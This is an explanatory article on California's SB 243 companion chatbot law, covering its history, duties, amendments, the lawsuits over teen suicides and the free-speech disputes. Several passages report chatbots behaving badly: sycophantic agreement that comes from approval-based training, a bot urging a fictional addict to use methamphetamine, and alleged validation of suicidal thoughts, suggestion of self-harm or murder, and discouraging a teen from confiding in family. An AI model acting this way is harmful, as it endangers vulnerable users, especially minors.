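# Children Now and SB 243, California's companion chatbot law

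## Why California took up companion chatbots, and who Children Now is

SB 243 is a California law that sets safety requirements for companies whose chatbots can act as a friend, partner or confidant. Children Now is a children's advocacy group in Oakland that has become increasingly involved in the state's chatbot legislation. The group campaigned for a different online-safety bill in the same year as SB 243, but that campaign is not evidence that it supported this one.

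### From customer service to companionship

Businesses first used chatbots mostly to answer customers' questions. The simplest ones walk a user through a menu. Slightly better ones scan a question for keywords and return a stored answer. Legislative staff describe both kinds in *Companion chatbots*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis of the bill.

A companion chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that learns from huge amounts of text to write new replies. Its makers add features that a parcel-tracking bot doesn't need, such as a persona and a memory of earlier conversations. On Replika, a well-known companion app, users choose the bot's name and avatar and can write its backstory, and those who pay can make it a partner or spouse. The Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis, *Companion chatbots* (2025), quotes an NPR report that users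 of a rival app, Character.AI, have made millions of bots, some of them imitating parents, girlfriends or therapists. Companion chatbots have a warm, encouraging tone, and some apps message inactive users to say they are missed.

A main point of dispute was whether general assistants such as ChatGPT belong in the same category as companion chatbots. Government Technology's *California Lawmakers Worry AI Chatbots Harming Teens* separates the two by purpose, since companies design companion apps to simulate an emotional bond and assistants for other work. TechNet, a technology trade group, similarly argued that users of a general assistant are much less likely to be confused about whether it is a bot. Assembly staff answered that confusion was not the issue, citing a *New York Times* profile of a woman who fell in love with ChatGPT after prompting it to play a neglectful boyfriend. She had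 written the part herself, so she presumably knew it was a bot, but she became attached anyway. The staff had the better argument on this point, because a general assistant can already converse, take on a character and draw on past exchanges, and the user can supply whatever else a companion app would provide.

It is less clear how many people use assistants this way. Assembly staff cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small subset treated it as a companion, though that subset reported more loneliness. Senate staff quoted researchers who analysed a million ChatGPT interaction logs and ranked sexual role-play as the second most popular use. Both results could be correct, since a small group of heavy users could account for a large share of the logged interactions.

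### Sycophancy

The technical concern behind the bill is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please and agree with its user. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced it to training. Developers use reinforcement learning to adjust a model toward responses that earn a reward, which can depend partly on users' approval. Because people tend to approve of replies that agree with them, a model trained on their approval will lean toward agreement, even when it should object.

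The effect can build on itself when a user is in distress. Suppose someone writes that they are a burden to their family. A sycophantic chatbot accepts this as true and responds with sympathy, the user takes the sympathy as confirmation, and their next message is more despairing. If the chatbot remembers past sessions, the belief carries over into the next day's conversation.

Staff had some evidence that this happens. In one experiment, researchers gave a chatbot a fictional user who was trying to quit methamphetamine, and the chatbot encouraged him to take more. In spring 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew part of an update to its GPT-4o model after four days because the model had become too flattering. One user reported that it had praised them for stopping their medication. These examples show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. The statistical evidence is also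 limited. StateScoop's *Citing risk to kids, California bill targets controversial AI 'companion' chatbots* (2025) describes an MIT Media Lab study that linked heavier daily use to more loneliness and dependence. Chatbots could be making people lonely, or lonely people could be using chatbots more, and probably both are partly true.

### The cases

Individual families did more than any study to advance the bill. State Senator Steve Padilla, the San Diego Democrat who wrote it, often appeared with Megan Garcia, a mother from Florida. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 at age 14, after months of conversation with a Character.AI bot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia sued in federal court that October, alleging that the bot had drawn her son into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship that led to his death. She has also said that it never referred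 him to a crisis line. His death and his attachment to the bot are well documented, but no court ruled at trial on the lawsuit's claim that the bot caused his death.

In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had rehired the start-up's founders and licensed some of its technology, agreed to settle lawsuits over teen suicides. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the Florida court dismissed the case there and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or seek to reopen the suit. The filings disclosed no terms and, according to Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026), contained no admission of liability. Judges still had to approve the settlements, the Associated Press (2026) noted. Character.AI had by then announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats.

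The second case staff presented to legislators came from Texas. J.F., a 17-year-old with autism, withdrew from his family, lost about 20 pounds and began to hurt himself over roughly six months of talking to several Character.AI bots. His family's lawsuit alleges that one bot raised the idea of self-harm and that another suggested murder as an acceptable response to his parents' limits on screen time. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that backed SB 243, wrote to the Assembly committee of "a teen trying to kill his parents", but the press accounts in the two analyses describe only a chatbot's suggestion, not an attempt. The Texas suit has also moved toward settlement. On 6 January 2026 the parties asked the court to pause it and said that their agreement would probably resolve similar cases too, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026).

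Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, after the spring and July committee analyses of SB 243 and about two weeks before the final votes. The case concerned ChatGPT, so it bore directly on the argument over general assistants. The family's lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), say the complaint alleges that GPT-4o fostered a psychological dependence, validated his suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him practical help toward ending his life.

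OpenAI denies that its product was responsible. In its formal answer, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The company's count and the family's account could both be accurate, because a chatbot can refer someone to a hotline and then continue the same conversation. That possibility matters for SB 243, which relies heavily on crisis referrals.

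The Raine case is still open. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the objection of Adam's father, and paused them all until a coordinating judge, Ethan Schulman, took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). By July, plaintiffs' lawyers were telling Schulman to expect 50 suits or more, and Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last years. The group had 33 suits on 1 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT counts as a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would put it outside the stricter rules of product liability.

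### How many teenagers use companions

Supporters of the bill had a national survey of how many teenagers used AI companions. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that backed SB 243 at the time, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in 2025 and published the results in July, the day after the bill cleared the Assembly Judiciary Committee. It found that 72% had used an AI companion, 52% used one at least a few times a month and 21% a few times a week. A third said they used companions for social interaction and relationships, which included conversation practice, mental health support and flirtation.

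The 72% figure includes anyone who had ever tried a companion, so the 52% figure is a better guide to habitual use, though it still includes teenagers who open an app three times a month. The survey measured use, not harm, but it suggests that Setzer and J.F. were not using an obscure product. Government Technology described teenage use as a driving force for Padilla, who told an April hearing that when conversations with companions go wrong, "consequences can mean life or death".

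### Children Now

Children Now was founded in 1988, according to the directory profile *Children Now*. In a press release, Children Now (2024) called itself a non-partisan, "whole-child" organisation for research, policy development and advocacy. "Whole-child" means in practice that it works on health, schooling, child care and foster care together. Its president, Ted Lempert, served four terms in the State Assembly and co-founded EdVoice, an education reform group. Children Now (2004) announced his appointment in September 2004, and he still held the post in June 2026.

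Chatbots are a small part of Children Now's work. Its staff grade the state on 30 issues that affect people from before birth to age 26 in *The 2026 California Children's Report Card* (2026). Its review of the year, *2025* (2025), lists victories that include more money for transitional kindergarten, longer home-visiting programmes for new parents and a stronger helpline for foster families. Its funders include the Gates Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Annie E. Casey Foundation.

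The review also covers online safety. Children Now sponsored the Digital Age Assurance Act, a bill by Assemblymember Buffy Wicks that aims to keep young children out of online spaces unsuited to their age. In Sacramento, a sponsor is usually the organisation that brings a bill to a legislator or helps advance it. SB 243 had no outside sponsor, and staff in both chambers called it "author-sponsored", meaning Padilla put it forward himself.

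Much of Children Now's influence comes from the Children's Movement of California, a network it coordinates. The network includes service providers, parent and student groups, businesses, faith groups and civic organisations, and it passed 6,000 members in 2025. Members choose which of its campaigns to join. More than 380 organisations, equal to about 6% of the membership, signed the campaign for the Digital Age Assurance Act, and more than 460 joined another against a cut to the foster-care helpline. A campaign therefore represents the organisations that sign it, and the network's size is little indication of how many members hold a view on any particular bill.

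### How SB 243 became law

A California bill starts in one chamber, where policy committees examine its substance and an appropriations committee examines its cost. The full chamber then votes, and the other chamber repeats the process. If the second chamber changes the text, the first must vote again to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. The governor then signs or vetoes the bill. SB 243 completed this process in under nine months, according to LegiScan's *Companion chatbots* (2025).

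| Date in 2025 | Step | Vote (for–against) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 January | Introduced in the Senate | |
| 8 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 12–0 |
| 30 April | Senate Health Committee | 8–0 |
| 23 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
| 3 June | Full Senate | 28–5 |
| 8 July | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 11–1 |
| 15 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
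| 29 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–1 |
| 10 September | Full Assembly | 59–1 |
| 11 September | Senate concurrence | 33–3 |
| 13 October | Signed by Governor Gavin Newsom | |

One roll-call listing gives the June vote as 28–4, but the official history and the Assembly's analysis both give 28–5. The Assembly voted 59–1, with 20 of its 80 members not voting. Some Republicans opposed the bill in committee, and others backed it despite reservations. Assemblymember Diane Dixon, for example, disliked the provision that lets injured people sue but called the legislation "vital".

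Outside groups also put their views on record at committee hearings, by writing letters or speaking. Staff list the registered supporters and opponents at the end of each analysis. Each list applies only to the version of the bill the committee considered. The July list for SB 243 records positions on a version that the Assembly amended again on 4 September, six days before its final vote.

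## What SB 243 requires of chatbot operators

SB 243 added sections 22601 to 22606 to California's Business and Professions Code. According to the National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026), they have been in force since 1 January 2026, except for the annual reporting requirement, which begins in July 2027. The duties fall on operators, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has no exemption for small companies, so a two-person start-up that rents another firm's language model and sells access to a virtual boyfriend has the same duties as a large company.

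### What counts as a companion chatbot

Section 22601 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface, meaning users write or speak to it in ordinary words. The system must also give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The word "adaptive" probably excludes bots that select stored answers by menu or keyword. Most disputes will be about whether a chatbot can meet social needs, because nearly every chatbot that runs on a large language model meets the other conditions.

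SB 243 applies to a chatbot based on what it can do, regardless of what its maker intended. The text gives two ways a chatbot might meet social needs, "exhibiting anthropomorphic features" (seeming human) and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The words "including by" introduce them, which could make them either examples or requirements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025), a think tank's guide to the law, treats them as requirements. So do two lawyers, Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, who take the second to mean that the bot can recall a user's past interactions. But SB 243 doesn't mention memory, and it leaves "social needs" and "relationship" undefined. The operator of a bot that starts afresh in every session therefore has a good argument, but not a certain one, that the law doesn't cover the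 bot.

The law then exempts some products:

- **Business bots**, if their only use is customer service, a business's operations, productivity and analysis related to source information, internal research or technical assistance.
- **Video-game characters** that keep to the game. They must be unable to discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, or to keep up a conversation on anything else unrelated to the game.
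- **Stand-alone smart speakers** with a voice assistant, if they don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to draw an emotional response. A speaker could lose this exemption through a software update that adds a warm, talkative assistant with a memory.

The word "only" makes the business exemption less certain than it looks. In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025) give the example of a hotel's virtual concierge that books rooms but also remembers guests and chats to keep them engaged. It might count as a companion chatbot even though most of its work is customer service. They raise the same doubt about shopping assistants, banks' financial wellness bots and the "study buddies" on learning platforms. It is also unclear whether the exemption depends on how the business intends the bot to be used or on how customers actually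 use it. A hotel may intend its concierge only for bookings, but it can't easily stop a lonely guest from writing to it every night.

SB 243 clearly covers a romantic companion app, because the app offers a human-like partner who remembers the user and no exemption applies.

A general assistant with memory, such as ChatGPT, is probably a companion chatbot too, because it can provide company to a user who asks for it. The business exemption doesn't cover ChatGPT, since people don't use it only for work. Legislative staff wrote in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, that ChatGPT and Gemini can be companion chatbots. They quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announcing that ChatGPT can "act like a friend". Eichen and Leong also expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Neither view binds a court,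 but the definition's wording supports both.

A game character that will discuss mental health loses the video-game exemption, but it is a companion chatbot only if it also meets the law's definition. An innkeeper who remembers that a player's father died and asks about it the next evening probably meets the definition, while a medic who answers one question about panic attacks and then forgets the player probably doesn't.

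A mock-interview tool is harder to place, but it most likely falls outside the definition. It plays a hiring manager, adapts its questions and sounds human, but interview practice is not much of a social need, and a tool that keeps no record of the candidate afterwards can't sustain a relationship. Its maker couldn't safely rely on the business exemption, since interview practice doesn't fit neatly under any of the listed uses. If the maker added a coaching feature that remembered the user was nervous and checked in before the interview, the tool would start to resemble a study buddy.

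### Duties to every user

An operator must give a clear and conspicuous notice that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. One user's confusion isn't enough to trigger this duty, and an operator whose app is presented as AI throughout may never have to give the notice. The notice also does little for people who become attached to a chatbot while knowing it is artificial, like the woman in the *New York Times* profile.

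The crisis protocol is the most important duty to users of all ages. An operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

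SB 243 leaves most of the protocol's design to the operator. The chatbot doesn't have to end the conversation, and nobody has to review it or tell a parent. Referrals like those OpenAI says ChatGPT gave in the Raine case could satisfy the law's referral requirement even if the chatbot gave dangerous replies in between. Those replies would be evidence that the protocol was inadequate, but because the duty is to maintain a protocol, an operator could argue that it had one and that it failed on this occasion.

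Oregon's law goes further by requiring providers to draw on clinical best practices when deciding how the chatbot responds to someone who remains suicidal after receiving crisis resources, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

Finally, operators must tell users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. This notice must appear on the app, browser or any other format through which users reach the platform. Operators don't have to name an age or a risk, so one generic line is probably enough.

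### Duties to known minors

Three further duties apply when the operator knows that a user is under 18. It must tell the user that they are talking to AI, even if a reasonable person wouldn't be misled. It must also, by default, remind the user at least every three hours during continuing interactions to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law doesn't define "continuing", so it's unclear whether a half-hour pause restarts the three hours. New York requires a similar three-hour notice for users of any age, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

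The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from depicting sexually explicit conduct in images or other visual form, or from telling the minor outright to engage in it. The law uses the federal definition of that conduct, which includes sexual intercourse, masturbation, sexual abuse and the explicit display of genitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the law firm ZwillGen.

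This leaves a large gap, because a chatbot could write a long sexual scene with a 14-year-old without producing an image or directly telling the child to do anything. SB 243 would apply to conversations like those Megan Garcia described in her lawsuit only if the bot told her son to engage in sexual conduct.

### When an operator "knows"

SB 243 doesn't define "knows", and it doesn't require operators to ask for a user's age or check the answer. If a 13-year-old never states an age, the operator has no obvious knowledge that the user is a minor, and none of its duties toward minors apply. The same is generally true if the child enters a false adult birth date and nothing else indicates their real age.

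The harder case is a child who signs up as an adult and later tells the chatbot about their eighth-grade homework. The operator's servers then hold a strong clue that the user is a minor, but perhaps no employee has read it. A court could decide that the company knows whatever its system has processed, or only the age it has recorded for the user. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the answer to depend on what information the operator collects and on how SB 243 interacts with the state's age-signal law, the Digital Age Assurance Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026) explains that under that act, a developer that receives a signal of a user's age range has actual knowledge of the age range even if the developer ignores the signal.

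Most of the 12 state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared apply their protections for minors if a company either knows that a user is a minor or has constructive knowledge, meaning it should have realised this from the circumstances. Colorado also requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age. California's wording is weaker and gives operators an incentive to learn less about their users' ages, because they then have fewer duties to them.

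### The annual report

From 1 July 2027, each operator must report every year to the Office of Suicide Prevention, part of the state's Department of Public Health. The report has three items:

- the number of crisis referrals the operator issued in the preceding calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal ideation
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal ideation or actions

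The first reports will therefore cover referrals from 2026. Operators may not include any other information, and the law expressly bars identifiers and personal information about users. The Office must post data from the reports on its website.

The referral count will be hard to interpret. One person can trigger many referrals, and operators' reports don't include the number of users, their ages or what happened after a referral. A high count might mean that many users are in distress or that the platform's detection is sensitive, and a low count could mean that the system misses most warning signs. Comparisons between companies will be unreliable unless they volunteer more context.

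Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". SB 243 defines neither the methods nor the term, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, so each company has to decide which phrases count as suicidal ideation. The think tank also sees a conflict with privacy. The published report contains no personal data, but an operator may have to analyse and keep very sensitive conversations to produce it.

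### The right to sue

SB 243 gives injured people a private right of action, which California's 2018 bot-disclosure law did not. A person who suffers "injury in fact as a result of a violation" can seek damages, reasonable attorney's fees and costs, and a court order to stop the violation. Damages are the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

The law doesn't define "injury in fact". In American law the phrase generally means a real harm to the person who sues, and Assembly staff paraphrased it as "actual harm". The plaintiff must also show that the injury resulted from the operator's violation.

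Suppose an operator knows that a user is 15 and has told her that the chatbot is AI. She talks to it from noon until 7 p.m. without a break and gets no reminders. The operator owed her one by 3 p.m. and another by 6 p.m. If each missed reminder is a separate violation, the minimum is 2 × $1,000 = $2,000.

| Her situation | Minimum for two violations | Damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No injury | Does not apply | $0 |
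| Injury, with $600 in actual damages | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Injury, with $5,000 in actual damages | $2,000 | $5,000 |

If the operator had also never told her that the chatbot was AI, it would have broken a third duty and the minimum would rise to $3,000. The text doesn't specify how to count violations, so the operator could argue that one faulty setting on one afternoon is a single violation, which would cut the minimum for the missed reminders to $1,000.

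The girl with no injury gets nothing, even though the operator broke the law. The $1,000 is the minimum in damages for people who can already sue, and she can't sue over a missed notice that did her no harm. A claim could also fail on causation. If the long session led to a crisis that evening, her lawyers would need to show that the missing reminders contributed to it, and the operator would argue that a teenager seven hours into a conversation would have dismissed the reminders anyway.

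Damages could still be large for a company with many young users. If 10,000 known minors each proved an injury from two missed reminders, the minimum damages would be $20 million. VonCannon and colleagues warned of consumer class actions for this reason, and also warned of enforcement by the state attorney general. SB 243 gives no public official the power to sue, so a prosecutor would have to sue under other laws, which section 22606 leaves in place.

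### Where the law stands in late 2026

Operators have had to publish details of their crisis protocols since January. They don't have to file them centrally until the reports begin, so anyone comparing protocols before then must check each operator's website.

Plaintiffs have started to use the law. Focal News' *Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Maker* (December 2026) describes a suit in Los Angeles County Superior Court by a mother whose 9-year-old daughter allegedly downloaded PolyBuzz, a sexual chatbot app, through a YouTube advertisement. She is suing Google and Cloud Whale Interactive Technology for negligence and product liability, and cites violations of the state's "new chatbot law", almost certainly SB 243. The case could test several of the law's weak points. She may have to show that the operator knew her daughter was a child, and that the explicit conversations included an image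 or direct statement that the law covers. Google could also argue that running an advertisement doesn't make it an operator.

Other plaintiffs rely on older kinds of claims. The law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) sued Character.AI and Google in federal court in California that August and didn't mention SB 243 when it announced the case. SB 243 still allows such claims, which don't depend on its narrow list of duties.

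Padilla tried to strengthen the minors' provisions almost immediately. In January 2026 he replaced the contents of SB 300, a bill about public officials' conflicts of interest, with amendments to SB 243. The amendments would have required operators to prevent sexual content outright, rather than take reasonable measures to prevent it, as SB 243 requires. They would have covered written as well as visual material, and "facilitating the exchange" of it.

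The bill was inconsistent about what operators had to know. Its text changed "knows" to "has actual knowledge", which is if anything narrower, while the official digest said "constructive knowledge". The American Academy of Pediatrics, California supported the bill partly because it believed operators could no longer escape responsibility by lacking confirmation of a user's age, but the operative text didn't make that change.

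TechNet and two other business groups objected that a single failure could make a company liable however good its safeguards were. Assembly staff agreed that liability would no longer depend on the measures a company took, but replied that if the risk to companies was so significant, it raised questions about whether the products were safe for minors. The groups had a fair point about liability, since no developer can guarantee every output of a language model. Their claim that SB 243 had "no clear gaps" to fill was weaker, because the law leaves much written sexual content unrestricted.

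SB 300 passed the Senate 38–0 and cleared two Assembly committees but did not become law. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records that it went to the inactive file on 30 August, before a vote of the full Assembly, probably because another Padilla bill, SB 1119, was about to delete the provisions that SB 300 would have amended. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on 10 September, and that OpenAI supported the bill.

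Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer limits the children's protections to users the operator knows are minors. Operators will have to determine each user's age or give everyone those protections. The rest of SB 243 stays, including the crisis protocol, the annual report and the right to sue. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets no delayed date for deleting the known-minor duties, so they end when the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of their replacements start on 1 July, and for the six months in between, neither law will require break reminders for minors or the specific measures against sexual content.

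After that, an operator will have to limit the 15-year-old to one hour per session and two hours a day by default, and only a parent can change those settings. If the operator ignores the limits, her family can sue for actual harm, but without the $1,000 minimum. A public prosecutor can also seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation, or $15,000 for each intentional one.

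## How the bill was narrowed, and the dispute over weakening

Between January and July 2025, Senator Padilla's amendments mostly made SB 243 broader and stricter. On 4 September, a single set of amendments reversed much of that. Several children's groups then decided the bill was no longer worth supporting, while part of the technology industry came to find it acceptable.

### From January to July

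The bill that Padilla introduced on 30 January was mainly about minors, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) show. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from rewarding minors at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the product more. For example, a companion might send an affectionate selfie after three messages one day and after thirty the next, and the uncertainty keeps the user writing. The bill also required third-party audits and annual counts of minors' suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts and deaths. It had no crisis protocol or right to sue.

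Padilla added both on 24 March and dropped the counts of attempts and deaths, which an operator could rarely know. Four days later he extended the protections to users of all ages and added the definition of a companion chatbot that became law. He also required a notice, at the start of every interaction and at least every three hours after that, stating that the chatbot was artificial. The July amendments required auditors to be independent and operators to publish a summary of the results.

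### What changed on 4 September

Padilla made the September amendments on the Assembly floor, after the last committee had voted. According to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, two people briefed on the talks said he drafted them in consultation with Governor Newsom's office. Padilla said he worked "very collaboratively" with the office.

| | Text of 3 July | Text of 4 September |
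| --- | --- | --- |
| AI notices | For all users, at the start and every three hours | Only if a reasonable person would be misled, except for known minors |
| Unpredictable rewards and engagement | Reasonable steps to prevent both | No provision |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | None |
| What operators report | Times they detected suicidal ideation, and times the chatbot brought up suicide | Crisis referrals issued, and protocols |
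| Exemptions | Customer service bots | Also other business tools, some video-game characters and some smart speakers |
| Duties specific to minors | None | AI disclosure, break reminders and measures against some sexual content |
| Start of reporting | No delayed date | 1 July 2027 |

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses told senators in *SB 243* (2025), the last staff analysis before the final vote, that the amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. Assembly staff wrote in the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025) that self-reporting had replaced the audits. That description was too favorable to the amendments, because the July text already required both.

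One change broadened the bill. The July text required the crisis protocol to address only suicidal thoughts that a user expressed. The September text requires a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, so it also covers a chatbot that raises the subject first.

The new reporting rule counts referrals to crisis hotlines instead of detections of suicidal thoughts and cases in which the chatbot raised suicide. Suppose a user writes four messages about wanting to die in one evening, and the chatbot twice brings up suicide unprompted. The platform detects all four messages but shows a hotline notice only after the first. Under the July text, it would have reported four detections and two cases in which the chatbot raised the subject. Under the September text, it reports one referral. With the same conversation, a platform that showed the notice after each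 of the four messages would report four referrals. The two figures differ only because of how often each platform shows the notice, and neither shows that the chatbot brought up suicide.

### The case that the bill had become harmful

On 7 September Tech Oversight California, a group that campaigns for regulation of technology companies, withdrew its support. Its executive director, Haworth (2025), in *SB 243*, a letter to Padilla, gave four reasons:

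1. Users would get fewer notices, and the protections for minors would depend on knowledge of age that operators could easily avoid having.
2. The exemptions covered products that children use, including video games and Amazon's Alexa speakers.
3. No independent party would check whether operators complied.
4. Reporting would not start until July 2027, although the harms were already happening.

Haworth concluded that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection" and set a precedent that other states might follow.

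The complaint about notices is right. A 13-year-old who had never given her age would have seen regular notices under the July text and may see none under the September one. Haworth's claim that the amendments "set the lowest possible bar" against exposing minors to sexual material is weaker. The bar is low, and the duty covers only known minors, but it improves on the July text, which had no such duty. The September amendments also added the break reminders.

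The exemptions matter less than they first appear, since a game character that can discuss self-harm doesn't qualify. Padilla also kept general assistants in the bill, which probably affects far more teenagers than the exemptions do. On 27 August, the day after Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, he told every legislator in a letter that the bill had to keep applying to ChatGPT. The letter, published by the California State Senate (2025), quoted OpenAI's admission that its safeguards could become "less reliable in long interactions" and cited the company's figure of more than 9 million weekly users in California. The amendments eight days later did not change the main definition.

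There is no comparable answer on audits. TechNet and its allies had argued that audits would add significant costs for general assistants without reducing risk much, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis of the July text. The audit provision also didn't define "regular" or set any qualifications for auditors, but those were reasons to define the audits better. Without audits, outsiders may learn that a crisis protocol doesn't work only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Padilla seems to have agreed that audits were useful, because he included annual independent audits in his follow-up bill the next year (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*).

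The reporting delay is also hard to justify by the state's workload, because Assembly fiscal staff had found that the Department of Public Health could handle the reports with its existing personnel. Companies did need time to set up a way to count referrals, but the public has to wait 18 months after the law takes effect to see any figures.

Even if all four complaints were correct, they wouldn't show that the bill was worse than no bill. Haworth called it "worse than doing nothing" in a comment to *The Sacramento Bee* that KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025) repeated. That would be true only if the law made parents less careful or took the place of a better law. Haworth offered no evidence about parents in the letter. Haworth also warned in it that the amendments could "limit pathways to redress", although the amendments kept the right to sue and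 left claims under other laws in place.

Later descriptions of the law give the critics some support. After Governor Gavin Newsom signed it, Megan Garcia said that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to a child about suicide, but a crisis protocol can't guarantee that. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California’s leadership in protecting children* (2025), from his office, said that platforms must prevent minors from viewing sexually explicit images made by a chatbot. It left out that the duty covers only users the platform knows are minors and requires only reasonable measures. A parent who relied on either description would expect more protection than the law provides.

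Padilla defended the changes by telling Lima-Strong that he wanted the strongest possible protections, but that a bill needed the support of the legislature and the governor to provide "any protections at all". This defence is persuasive only if Newsom would have vetoed the July text. Newsom never publicly said he would, but his office's part in the amendments and his veto of a major AI safety bill the year before make it plausible.

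### Who withdrew and who stayed

The Assembly Judiciary Committee listed eight groups as supporters in July. The final Senate analysis listed three: the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, the California State Association of Psychiatrists and the National AI Youth Council.

Three of the five missing groups withdrew in letters that Lima-Strong obtained: Tech Oversight, Common Sense Media, and the American Academy of Pediatrics, California. Common Sense Media (2025) had endorsed the bill within days of its introduction. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, called what happened to SB 243 "very disappointing". The American Academy of Pediatrics, California, wrote that the weakened bill might convince families that they were "safeguarded when they are not", and warned that it risked becoming "an empty gesture" unless lawmakers restored the audits and other key protections. Mothers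 Against Media Addiction, which wasn't on the July list, also said that it no longer supported the bill.

The bill had lost the provision the pediatricians praised most. Their earlier letter, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), focused on unpredictable rewards and pressure to keep using a chatbot. Oddly, Haworth's four reasons didn't include the deletion of the limits on these features, even though those limits were the part of the bill aimed most directly at how companies design companions to hold users' attention.

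The Transparency Coalition is also missing from the final list, but it didn't withdraw. In July it had given three reasons for its support: less coercive behaviour by chatbots, frequent notices and a crisis protocol. The amendments deleted the first and narrowed the second. Its founders still thanked Senator Steve Padilla for "critically important and timely legislation" in his office's *California Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards*. Absence from the list alone therefore doesn't make the fifth missing group, the California Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry, a critic.

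Being on the list also does not prove that a group approved of the final text. In the letter quoted in the final analysis, the psychiatrists praised annual reports on suicidal ideation "detected among minor users", a requirement Padilla had rewritten in March.

### The free-speech problem

Some of the cuts made the bill easier to defend in court. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argued that parts of SB 243 would violate the First Amendment. Courts apply strict scrutiny to most laws that regulate speech because of its content, which means the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest.

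The EFF accepted that preventing suicide was probably a compelling interest, but it thought the crisis protocol was too vague to be narrowly tailored because a company couldn't tell which protocol would be good enough, especially given the bill's phrase "including, but not limited to". The EFF also doubted that addiction to chatbots was serious enough to justify limiting how they engage adults.

Assembly Judiciary staff also worried about the annual report. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court held that the requirement forced companies to speak about controversial content, that strict scrutiny applied and that the state had less burdensome options. SB 243 similarly made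 operators identify and count conversations about suicide. Staff thought the bill was easier to defend because it was narrower, didn't concern political speech and served suicide prevention. They noted that Padilla was interested in refining the wording.

| Provision | Objection | After 4 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on rewards and engagement | Restricts chatbots' speech to adults (EFF) | Gone, with the provision |
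| Crisis protocol | Based on content, and vague (EFF) | Remains |
| Warning that chatbots may not suit some minors | Assumes that all companion chatbots pose a risk (EFF) | Remains |
| Annual report | Resembles the law in *X Corp.* (Assembly staff) | Partly met |

The amendments only partly addressed the last objection. Operators now have to count their own referrals rather than what users and chatbots say about suicide. But they must also report their protocols for detecting and removing suicidal ideation and for prohibiting certain replies. This duty to disclose rules about content arguably resembles the law in *X Corp.* more than the original counting requirement did.

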